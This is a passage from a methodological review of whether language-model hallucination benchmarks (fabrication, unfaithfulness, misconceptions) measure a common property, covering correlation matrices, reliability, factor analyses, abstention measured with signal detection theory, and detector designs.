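The invented results pass all three comparisons, so fabrication and unfaithfulness look like separate constructs with a weak relation. If they were one construct, the correlations between the two failures (0.15 and 0.20) would be nearly as high as the correlations between measures of the same failure (0.60 and 0.55). Sharing a format also raises the correlation between the two failures by about 0.2, which is a method effect.

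A researcher who had only the two multiple-choice tests would find a correlation of 0.35, and one who compared multiple-choice fabrication with written unfaithfulness would find 0.20. Neither could tell how much the test format affected the result. General ability is a further problem because it can raise all six correlations at once.

With three or more types of failure, we can also apply Campbell and Fiske's check that the correlations between them follow the same pattern in every format. If recall errors correlate more strongly with fabrication than with unfaithfulness in multiple choice, they should also do so in written answers.

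Existing benchmarks don't fit such a grid. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody varied the benchmarks' formats systematically and that many benchmarks only loosely define what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with 29 experts and found weaknesses in the concepts, tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from the benchmarks. So researchers have to look for pairs of benchmarks that share either a failure or a format, but not both.

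### How noise affects the rankings

The reliabilities matter because noise shrinks correlations. A true correlation of 0.8 between tests with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 appears as 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root gives an estimate of the true one. This correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If they are too low, the corrected figure will be too high and can even exceed 1, the maximum possible correlation.

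Ganesh and Shokri's data can be used to estimate reliability. They gave up to 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions under many versions of the prompt, for example with the answer options in a different order. Llama-2-13B-Chat gave different answers to 61% of the Med-HALT questions depending on the version, but its overall accuracy stayed near 35%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

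A reliability coefficient is not reported, but the published means and standard deviations imply one. It is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between prompts. On TruthfulQA, the models' average accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, while a single model's accuracy varies by about 1 point from prompt to prompt, so the reliability is about 0.96. On FEVER, where models judge whether a claim is true, it is about 0.72. That falls to about 0.4 without Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which averaged 82% when no other model exceeded 65%.

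The TruthfulQA figure is probably too optimistic, because its prompts differed only in the order of six example questions. New questions or a new format could change the scores more. Ranks can also be unstable even when reliability is high. On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models averaged between 27.9% and 29%, and a typical model's accuracy changed by about half a percentage point between prompts, so the order of those ten is largely arbitrary.

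Reliable scores can also be wrong because of a faulty answer key. If TruthfulQA marks a defensible answer wrong, it penalises the models that give it on every run. The correction for noise does not remove this error, because the error is consistent.

### A 2024 matrix of nine benchmarks

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) introduced a method of ranking models by how far their output agrees with the output of other models. The researchers compared it with scores from a public hallucination leaderboard, and they also published the rank correlations between nine of the leaderboard's benchmarks. These were:

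- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- TruthfulQA
- XSum and CNN/DailyMail, which test summarization
- FaithDial, which tests whether dialogue is free of hallucination
- MemoTrap, which tests whether a model falls back on memorised text
- three HaluEval tests, in which the model has to recognise hallucinations in question answering, summaries and dialogue

The nine benchmarks form 36 pairs, and their correlations average close to zero.

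| Pairs | Rank correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | −0.72 to 0.67 | 0.06 |
| HaluEval tests with each other | 0.20, 0.30, 0.67 | 0.39 |
| A HaluEval test with another benchmark for the same task | −0.63, −0.50, −0.13, 0.27, 0.33 | −0.13 |
| XSum with CNN/DailyMail | −0.03 | |

At first sight this looks like a strong method effect. The HaluEval tests cover different tasks in the same format, and they correlate better with each other than with other tests of the same task. The two summarization tests, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, have a correlation of about zero. The leaderboard scores XSum with FactKB, a model that checks factual accuracy, and CNN/DailyMail with BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts.

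The sample is too small to support much of this. The paper lists ten text models besides GPT-4, but its correlations are consistent with only nine. For nine models without ties, the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − Σd²/120. Since Σd² is always even, ρ must be a multiple of 1/60, and all 36 published values match multiples of 1/60 after rounding. Two of those values, 0.40 and 0.63, would be impossible with ten models, also without ties.

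With nine models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.70 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Only one of the 36 correlations is that strong, the −0.72 between TriviaQA and XSum. The next largest is −0.68. If none of the benchmarks were related, chance should produce about two correlations of at least 0.70 in 36. The −0.03 between the summarization tests is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.65.

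The correlations also vary about as much as they would by chance. If nine models were ranked at random on two tests, the correlation between the rankings would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35. The typical size of a correlation in the matrix (its root mean square) is 0.36. The higher agreement among the HaluEval tests may therefore be luck.

The average of all 36 correlations, 0.06, is more informative than any single one. By a rough calculation, if every pair of benchmarks truly correlated at 0.5, a sample of nine independent models would give an average that low less than 1% of the time. This is evidence against a strong property common to all nine scores. But much of the result comes from XSum, which has correlations of −0.1 or lower with six of the other benchmarks. Without XSum, the average rises to 0.18, and the chance of an average that low rises to about 4%.

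The models were also not independent, since nine of the ten listed descend from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. All ten have about 7 billion parameters. Models this similar may differ little in whatever the benchmarks all measure, which would lower the correlations. Adding much weaker and much stronger models would probably increase the agreement between benchmarks, though differences in general ability could explain that.

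Noise in the benchmarks is a less likely explanation for the low average correlation. Even if every benchmark had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for it would raise an average correlation of 0.06 to 0.12.

The same paper also contains some evidence for a common property. The researchers had each model write biographies of people from 238 Wikipedia passages, then checked each sentence against biographies by eight models. The models whose biographies agreed best with the others tended to have the best average rank on ten leaderboard scores. The correlation was 0.77, and 0.82 when more self-consistent models were given greater weight. No single leaderboard score had a correlation above 0.57 with that average. An average over ten tests is less noisy than any one of them, so a common property could show up in the average even if it is hard to see in individual pairs of tests.

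The 0.82 correlation is likely to be too high, because the researchers chose the weighting strength that gave the highest correlation. With about ten models, even the unweighted 0.77 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.3. The average rank is also an odd target, since XSum correlated at −0.70 with it despite being one of the ten scores that went into it. The result may also arise just because models that write better biographies are better at most tasks.

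### New factual questions against old ones

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared a new test of factual recall with three older benchmarks. They had a language model write questions from Wikipedia passages and kept those whose answers the passages supported. A model's score is the share of questions it either answers correctly or declines to answer. The models declined only 2.3% of the questions on average, so the score is close to plain accuracy.

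| Older benchmark | Rank correlation with the new questions |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.41 |

The figures appear to come from 20 models, because Deniz and colleagues count 190 pairs of models, which is the number of pairs 20 models make. Twenty models are enough to show that the recall tests agree, since a correlation of 0.84 suggests a true value between roughly 0.6 and 0.9.

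The new test's agreement with SimpleQA is also close to the highest one could expect, because it nearly matches the agreement between versions of the new test. Deniz and colleagues generated the test three times, and on average two versions put about 87% of model pairs in the same order, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.9. The agreement with SimpleQA is good evidence of convergent validity for factual recall, although all these tests have a similar format of short questions with checkable answers.

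TruthfulQA correlates much less with the new questions than SimpleQA does (0.41 versus 0.84), as one would expect if imitative misconceptions were a separate construct. But the 0.41 is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Random noise in TruthfulQA probably cannot explain the whole gap. If the true correlations were equal, TruthfulQA's reliability would have to be less than a quarter of SimpleQA's, since (0.41/0.84)² is about 0.24. That is unlikely because TruthfulQA's estimated reliability in Ganesh and Shokri's data is 0.96, though this estimate comes from older models and one format. Faulty answer keys could still explain the gap.

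These results also don't show how TruthfulQA and SimpleQA correlate. If three benchmarks are scored on the same models and two of the correlations between them are a and b, the third must lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. Here a = 0.84 and b = 0.41, so the correlation between SimpleQA and TruthfulQA could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.84.

Combining different tests into one score can make it less informative. The older hallucination score that includes SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA correlated with the new questions at 0.71, which is lower than SimpleQA or TriviaQA alone. Deniz and colleagues found a more extreme case in safety testing, where the average of nine tests had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how well models refused new harmful requests. The average of the seven tests that also measure refusal correlated at 0.85. The other two, which check whether the output contains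 harmful language, correlated slightly negatively and cancelled out the rest.

### Shared formats in a larger study

Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, far more models than in the 2024 matrix. They examined whether benchmarks agree because of what they are meant to measure or because of how they measure it. Their study has no "hallucination" category, so it cannot show directly whether hallucination benchmarks agree.

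They assigned each benchmark to one of eleven concepts, such as knowledge, reasoning or refusal, mostly based on how its creators described it. They then removed four benchmarks on which the best models scored too close to the median, and four on which scores depended on following the answer format. The second four included WikiFact, a test of factual recall, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The bAbI prompt told models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

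They computed the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks and compared pairs for the same concept with pairs for different concepts. Excluding summarization, capability benchmarks for different concepts agreed as well on average as those for the same concept. For example, a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicts its rank on another reasoning benchmark. These capability benchmarks therefore have convergent validity but no discriminant validity. Benchmarks for the same safety concept agreed less well, and some correlations for refusal and bias were near or below zero.

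### Testing individual questions

Average scores can hide differences between questions, so Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability that model m answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ))),

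where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%.

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked which version predicted them better. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities predict no better than a single one, the two benchmarks can be treated as measuring the same thing.

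| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming separate abilities for different benchmarks helped less between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks than among reasoning benchmarks. This supports the finding from the rankings that the "knowledge" and "reasoning" labels don't correspond to distinct abilities. However, the method assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, which may be false for some of them. A small gain from assuming separate abilities also doesn't identify the ability that the benchmarks share, which could be general ability.

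The same test would suit hallucination benchmarks. If a single ability predicted models' answers about invented things and about a supplied document as accurately as two abilities did, that would be evidence that both kinds of answer measure one property. The researcher would need benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, along with each model's answer to every question.

### Does format matter more than the concept?

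To measure the effect of format, Desai and colleagues tested what predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a key exactly, and written answers marked by a judge model. Sharing a format predicted agreement better than sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

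This result is weaker than it looks because benchmarks that share a format mostly test the same concept too. Judge models mark nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so any two benchmarks marked by judges are both refusal benchmarks. The only refusal benchmark without a judge, a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests do. That would be expected if format affects rankings, but it is a single case.

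The bias benchmarks provide better evidence because several of them measure both gender and racial bias, which comes close to Campbell and Fiske's design. Desai and colleagues found that a gender score and a race score from the same test agreed better than gender scores from two different tests, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. The test therefore mattered more than the type of bias. Two scores from one benchmark share wording, format and a scoring rule, so the effect comes from the benchmark's design as a whole. The effect was about as large for models released before October 2024 as for later ones.

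A benchmark can also measure the wrong concept. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, given only that both often go to the gym. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

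### Where TruthfulQA belongs

Desai and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, alongside tests such as MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and MedQA (questions from medical board exams). The answers to individual questions seem to support this. Across the six pairs formed by the four knowledge benchmarks in that analysis, assuming separate abilities instead of a shared one improved the predictions by an average of only 0.002. Three of those pairs include TruthfulQA, so a large gain there would probably have raised the average.

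That appears to conflict with the correlation of 0.41 between TruthfulQA and Deniz and colleagues' new factual questions. Format may explain the difference. All four knowledge benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study were multiple choice, with prompts that told the model to reply only with A, B, C or D. Deniz and colleagues compared TruthfulQA with questions that models answered in their own words. Desai and colleagues also tested different models, including many small ones, down to 0.5 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability tends to raise every correlation. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to give the same models questions about misconceptions and ordinary factual questions, each in both formats.

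The study provides even less evidence about unfaithfulness. It includes XSum and CNN/DailyMail, but scores summaries by how many pairs of adjacent words they share with a reference summary. A summary can score well and still contain a claim that the article does not support.

### Abstention can reverse a correlation

Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise it for declining harmless ones. A single tendency to be cautious would raise one score and lower the other, so the negative correlation doesn't show that the benchmarks measure unrelated things. The large gain from separate abilities in their item-level test (0.062) doesn't show that there are two tendencies either, because the test cannot represent an inverse relation with a single ability.

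Declining to answer raises a model's score on a test that asks about invented names but lowers it on FACTS Parametric, so a negative correlation between the two benchmarks could come from a single tendency to abstain.

In HalluLens, wrong answers correlate with acceptance of made-up things at 0.62 to 0.86. Part of this agreement may be a method effect, because both tests come from the same team and use written answers. In the invented matrix, these correlations would belong with those for the pairs that share a format, 0.35 and 0.40.

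## Is anything left once general ability is removed?

Something is probably left once general ability is removed, but nobody has measured how much of it is common to different failures. General ability explains a large part of TruthfulQA scores and a smaller, less certain part of HaluEval scores. Some of the remainder seems to reflect how readily a model declines to answer.

### Partial correlation

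A test of recall and a test of unfaithfulness can correlate just because strong models do better on both. A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of equal general ability. If r_xy is the correlation between the tests, and r_xg and r_yg are their correlations with general ability, it is

(r_xy − r_xg · r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

The product r_xg · r_yg is the correlation that general ability would produce on its own. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.60, and each correlates with general ability at 0.75. General ability alone would produce 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which leaves 0.0375. Dividing that by 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375 gives a partial correlation of about 0.09. The correlation of 0.60 looked like good evidence for a common property, but it almost disappears once general ability is removed.

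Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. If each test correlated with general ability at 0.65, the partial correlation would be about 0.31. Controlling for a noisy ability score also removes too little of ability's effect. If the score in the first example had a reliability of 0.9, the corrected partial correlation would be about −0.07.

Controlling for general ability can also remove part of the property under study if the ability score gives credit for not hallucinating, as the current Intelligence Index does. A partial correlation of zero would mean only that two failures share nothing beyond general ability. Someone who thinks hallucinating less is simply part of being a better model could accept that result, but would then have little reason to publish a separate hallucination score.

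### Components and factors

Researchers usually estimate general ability from benchmark scores. They take a score matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

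If every pair of b benchmarks has correlation r, the first component explains a share (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the total variance. For twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.675, that share is 70%. Reporting that one component explains 70% of the variance therefore adds little to reporting that the average correlation is about two thirds.

*Factor analysis* gives each benchmark some variance of its own. With one factor, the rescaled score of model m on benchmark j is

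x_mj = λ_j f_m + e_mj.

Here f_m is the model's value on the factor, and λ_j is the benchmark's *loading*, or how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The last term, e_mj, is everything specific to the benchmark, including noise. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so two loadings of 0.75 again give 0.5625. Any link beyond that is a *residual correlation*, which is a partial correlation with the factor held constant.

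Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis has no error term. It therefore treats the effects of a benchmark's wording or answer format as part of ability.

The researcher also has to choose the number of factors. In *parallel analysis*, the researcher generates random score matrices of the same size and keeps only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts. In an *exploratory* model, every benchmark can load on every factor, and the researcher names the factors afterwards. In a *confirmatory* model, the researcher decides beforehand which benchmarks may load on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks how well the model reproduces the observed correlations.

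Two common measures of fit are the CFI and the RMSEA. The CFI compares the model with one in which no benchmarks correlate, and should be above about 0.90. The RMSEA measures the model's misfit, adjusted for its complexity, and should be below about 0.08.

Results are unreliable when few models are tested. An exploratory analysis with 27 tasks and three factors has 81 loadings to estimate, and chance patterns among 30 models can shift many of them. Related models make the problem worse. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of its strengths and weaknesses, so they provide much less information than a hundred independent models. If the base model is good at summaries and bad at arithmetic, those versions can make summarization and arithmetic look like separate factors. Kearns describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that reduced a set of 3,862 models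 from a public leaderboard to 591, partly to remove such redundancy.

### TruthfulQA and HaluEval in 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They collected models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used the first principal component as each model's capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

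They did this separately for 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. The first component explained 78% of the variance among the base models and 71% among the chat models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

| Score | Correlation with capability, base models | Correlation with capability, chat models |
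|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA, written: truthful | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA, written: informative | −0.49 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA, written: truthful × informative | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| HaluEval, all tasks | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| HaluEval, summarization | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.69 | 0.89 |

For chat models, the correlation of 0.81 means capability accounts for about two thirds of the variance in MC1 ranks (0.81² is about 0.66). Random noise probably explains little of the remaining third, because TruthfulQA scores changed little when Ganesh and Shokri reordered the example questions. The rest could come from real differences in how readily models repeat misconceptions, from the faulty answer key, or from the way MC1 scores long options.

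Ren and colleagues conclude that hallucination decreases "across the board" as capability rises. The chat-model results for HaluEval only partly support this. With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the correlations for question answering and summarization are smaller. The question-answering correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5. In addition, HaluEval tests whether models recognise hallucinations rather than how often they produce them.

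Across the chat models, capability alone would make MC1 and the overall HaluEval score correlate at about 0.46, the product of their separate correlations with capability (0.81 and 0.57). Only a correlation clearly above that would be evidence that the two benchmarks also measure something else in common.

### Why truthful and informative answers differ

Because the truthful score accepts "I have no comment", the combined score multiplies it by the share of answers that are informative.

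Among chat models, neither part has a strong correlation with capability (0.33 and 0.23), but their product does (0.73). This can happen when models of similar ability differ in how readily they commit to an answer. Four invented models show how:

| Invented model | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and cautious | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Weak and talkative | 50% | 90% | 45% |
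| Strong and cautious | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Strong and talkative | 70% | 95% | 67% |

The weak but cautious model scores higher on truthfulness alone than the strong model that answers more readily. Multiplying truthfulness by informativeness removes most of the effect of caution and puts both strong models ahead. The truthfulness score therefore depends on both ability and how readily a model answers, while the combined score mostly reflects ability.

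Among base models, by contrast, capability correlated positively with truthfulness (0.75) but negatively with informativeness (−0.49), so some of the more capable models' truthfulness presumably came from answers that gave little information. Capability correlated less strongly with their combined score (0.50) than with truthfulness alone.

### TruthfulQA in two factor analyses

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an exploratory factor analysis on 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three moderately correlated factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. TruthfulQA loaded on reasoning, alongside mathematics problems. The summarization tasks XSum and CNN/DailyMail loaded on comprehension, as did the recall test WikiFact.

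This looks like weak evidence that misconceptions are separate from recall and summarization, because the factor model fit poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26) and 21 of the 29 language models came from OpenAI, Cohere or AI21. A second, Bayesian analysis put these four tasks on the same factors as the first, but it used the same language models, so the grouping may still be peculiar to them.

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, had far more data: scores for 3,792 models on six benchmarks from the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In a one-factor model, the loadings were:

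| Benchmark | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.997 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.957 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.932 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.918 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.740 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.652 |

TruthfulQA had the lowest loading on the general factor, which leaves about 57% of its variance unexplained, compared with 13% for HellaSwag. Federiakin takes this as a sign that TruthfulQA reflects a distinct aspect of performance. But unexplained variance can come from anything peculiar to the benchmark, including its answer key. To show that this variance is related to hallucination, one would need a second hallucination benchmark that shares it, and the leaderboard had none.

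The one-factor model also fitted poorly (its RMSEA was 0.30), so Federiakin added the residual correlation that would improve the fit most, which was −0.56 between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Among models of equal general ability, those better at HellaSwag tended to be worse at TruthfulQA. Federiakin suggests that loosely defined common sense can conflict with factual accuracy. If so, a model that readily picks the familiar continuation would also tend to repeat familiar mistakes, which is how imitative misconceptions are thought to arise. Alternatively, some kinds of fine-tuning may raise TruthfulQA scores and lower HellaSwag scores for unrelated reasons.

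In the revised model, the raw scores are still positively correlated despite the −0.56. The two loadings alone predict a correlation of 0.934 × 0.656, or about 0.61, and the negative link reduces it to about 0.46. The link looks large because it applies only to the variance that the general factor leaves unexplained, and HellaSwag has little of it.

It is unclear how well this residual correlation would hold up. The revised model still fit poorly (RMSEA = 0.21), and a further adjustment produced a negative variance for ARC, which is impossible. The "general" factor was also almost identical to the ARC score, which had a loading of 0.997. Federiakin needed five residual correlations to fit the raw scores from the leaderboard's second version, which has no hallucination benchmark. Only two of them reappeared after a correction for random guessing, so residual correlations can depend on details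 of the scoring.

### General ability and model size

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) estimated general ability from the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes, including tests of science, programming, mathematics and tool use. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

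None of the ten is a hallucination benchmark, so the result can't show whether hallucination scores follow the same factor. But two hallucination benchmarks with similar loadings would correlate at about 0.6 to 0.9 even without any special connection between them, because some models are better than others overall.

Model size is easier to observe than general ability, but correcting for size leaves much of what strong models have in common. Kearns examined how far size explains the general factor, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what parameter count could predict. The partial correlation formula gives the same drop if every task correlates with size at about 0.55. Two hallucination benchmarks that remain correlated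 after a correction for size may therefore still be measuring general ability.

Kearns also built a *structured capabilities model*, in which a language model's size influences its underlying capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. In an ordinary factor model, the largest factor explained 72% of the variance shared across tasks. In the structured model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the ordinary model was largely a proxy for size.

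One of Kearns's comparisons weakens that explanation. The structured model includes size, but it also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the way progress slows near 0% and 100%. A version with the transformed scores and no size variable split the variance almost identically, into 41% and 37%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. Hallucination benchmarks, where many models score close to 0% or 100%, could likewise show one factor or two depending on how the researcher scales the scores.

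### Is willingness to abstain a dimension of its own?

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that a model can hallucinate because it lacks knowledge or because it answers on too little evidence. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. *Sensitivity* is how well the model distinguishes questions it should decline from those it should answer, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it declines.

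Let H be the share of questions a model declines when it should, and F the share it declines when it should answer. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to decisions about when a model should act, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion, and a positive c means a bias towards answering.

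Suppose model A declines 80% of questions about invented things and 20% of ordinary ones, while model B declines 95% and 48%. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, so they distinguish the two kinds of question equally well. But B is more willing to abstain, so its c is −0.8, while A's is 0. On a test that contains only invented names, A would fail four times as often as B (20% against 5%) entirely because of this difference in willingness to abstain.

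Real models seem to differ in this way. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. Its result is similar to that of HalluLens: models that abstained more on these concepts tended to abstain more on existing ones too. Its six main models had hallucination rates from 7% to 73%, and at least part of that range probably reflects differences in caution.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from tasks on which AI agents should sometimes decline to act. The criterion clustered by developer, with Anthropic's models close to neutral, Google's leaning most towards acting, and open-weight models in between. Sensitivity varied both within and between developers. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Those figures imply that the newer model declined about 46%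 of the tasks it should have declined, down from 56%, and wrongly declined about 8% of the others, down from 13%. A test containing only tasks that should be declined would show the newer model getting worse, even though it distinguished the two kinds of task about as well as the older one.

Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also seems partly separate from ability. Ren and colleagues scored the same models' confidence on MMLU in two ways. Among chat models, the Brier score, which rewards both accuracy and calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. A measure of calibration error alone, reversed so that higher is better, correlated at only 0.20, though it reached 0.48 and 0.39 on two other tests. A more accurate model isn't necessarily much better at judging when it is likely to be wrong.

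Willingness to abstain may still not be a stable trait. *Represented but misread* (2026) varied prompts to try to shift models' response bias. In the 14 comparisons where responses weren't already at an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time and sensitivity shifted in three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together. Models might all shift but keep the same order of caution, as people do when an exam starts to penalise wrong answers, but checking this would require testing the same models under several prompts.

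Willingness to abstain is therefore a plausible dimension separate from general ability, but nobody has shown that the same trait affects scores across different hallucination benchmarks. It should matter most when a model can avoid an error by declining to answer, and less when a summary misstates a figure. AA-Omniscience measures accuracy and hallucination rate separately, but one benchmark can't show whether a model that is cautious on its questions is also cautious elsewhere.

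### A study that could settle the question

A search of recent papers found no factor analysis that measures each failure in several ways. Without that, a factor for fabrication can't be told apart from the quirks of a single fabrication benchmark. A confirmatory model could separate them by treating each score as a sum of six parts:

score = aG + wW + hH + sF + tM + e

- G is general ability, estimated from benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.
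- W is willingness to abstain, estimated from questions that models may decline, under several prompts.
- H is a common tendency to hallucinate, which may affect every hallucination test.
- F is specific to one failure, such as fabrication or unfaithfulness.
- M is specific to one format, such as multiple choice or written answers marked by a judge model.
- e is whatever remains, including noise.

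Each test has its own loadings, written as lowercase letters. Each failure would need at least three tests, spread over at least two formats. Some tests should force an answer, because otherwise a general reluctance to answer could be mistaken for a low tendency to hallucinate.

The crucial comparison is between the full statistical model and one without H. If H improves predictions for held-out language models and the loadings on F are small, the failures behave as one construct. If H and F both matter, the failures are related constructs. If H adds nothing, the failures share only ability, caution and format. H might also load only on ignorance and fabrication, which would support a narrower construct. Predictions for held-out language models are a better test than fit to the original data, because an extra factor nearly always improves fit. The researchers should hold out whole model families,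 because fitting to close relatives of a test model could make the predictions look better than they are.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a leftover correlation of 0.3, researchers would need roughly 90 independent models, which is more than most existing studies include. They would need even more if the models were related. With the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, a leftover correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero.

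Researchers could also fit the statistical model to answers to individual questions, as Desai and colleagues did for knowledge tests. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests whether a single ability governs all planning tasks, so that they differ only in difficulty, and finds evidence for two abilities. It treats each combination of a language model and a test condition as a separate respondent. A hallucination study could do the same with prompts that encourage or discourage guessing, though adding conditions would not make up for having too few independent language models.

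## Does a detector built for one failure catch the others?

A detector built for one failure sometimes catches another, but it usually loses much of its accuracy. Detectors also lose accuracy when the failure stays the same and only the dataset changes, so most published drops in accuracy are weak evidence that the failures differ.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how far a response overlaps with another text. Rouge-L matches words that appear in both texts in the same order, and BertScore also counts words with similar meanings. Low overlap with a supplied document can indicate unfaithfulness, and low overlap with a reference answer can indicate any falsehood. However, a true answer in unusual words will also score badly against a reference answer.

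Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, so they are suited to detecting unfaithfulness. If a summary reports a revenue shortfall as a success, a good entailment model should detect the contradiction even if the summary shares most of its words with the article. These models can detect falsehoods and fabrications only if someone supplies reliable evidence to compare the text with.

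A language-model judge can in principle detect all five failures, but without outside evidence it is limited by its own knowledge, so it will probably accept a popular misconception that it shares.

Some detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form it is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would form three groups of one third each, so the entropy would be log 3, or about 1.1. If a model answered ten times that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, all ten answers would form one group and the entropy would be 0. Semantic entropy can therefore catch guesses that come from ignorance, but it tends to miss imitative misconceptions.

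*Probes* are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A linear probe estimates the probability that a response is bad as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations and the weights w and constant b come from training on labelled responses. A probe could register any failure that leaves a trace in the activations, which makes it the most direct way to check whether two failures leave the same trace. But it can also learn anything else that separates good from bad responses in its training data, such as their length.

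### Scoring a detector

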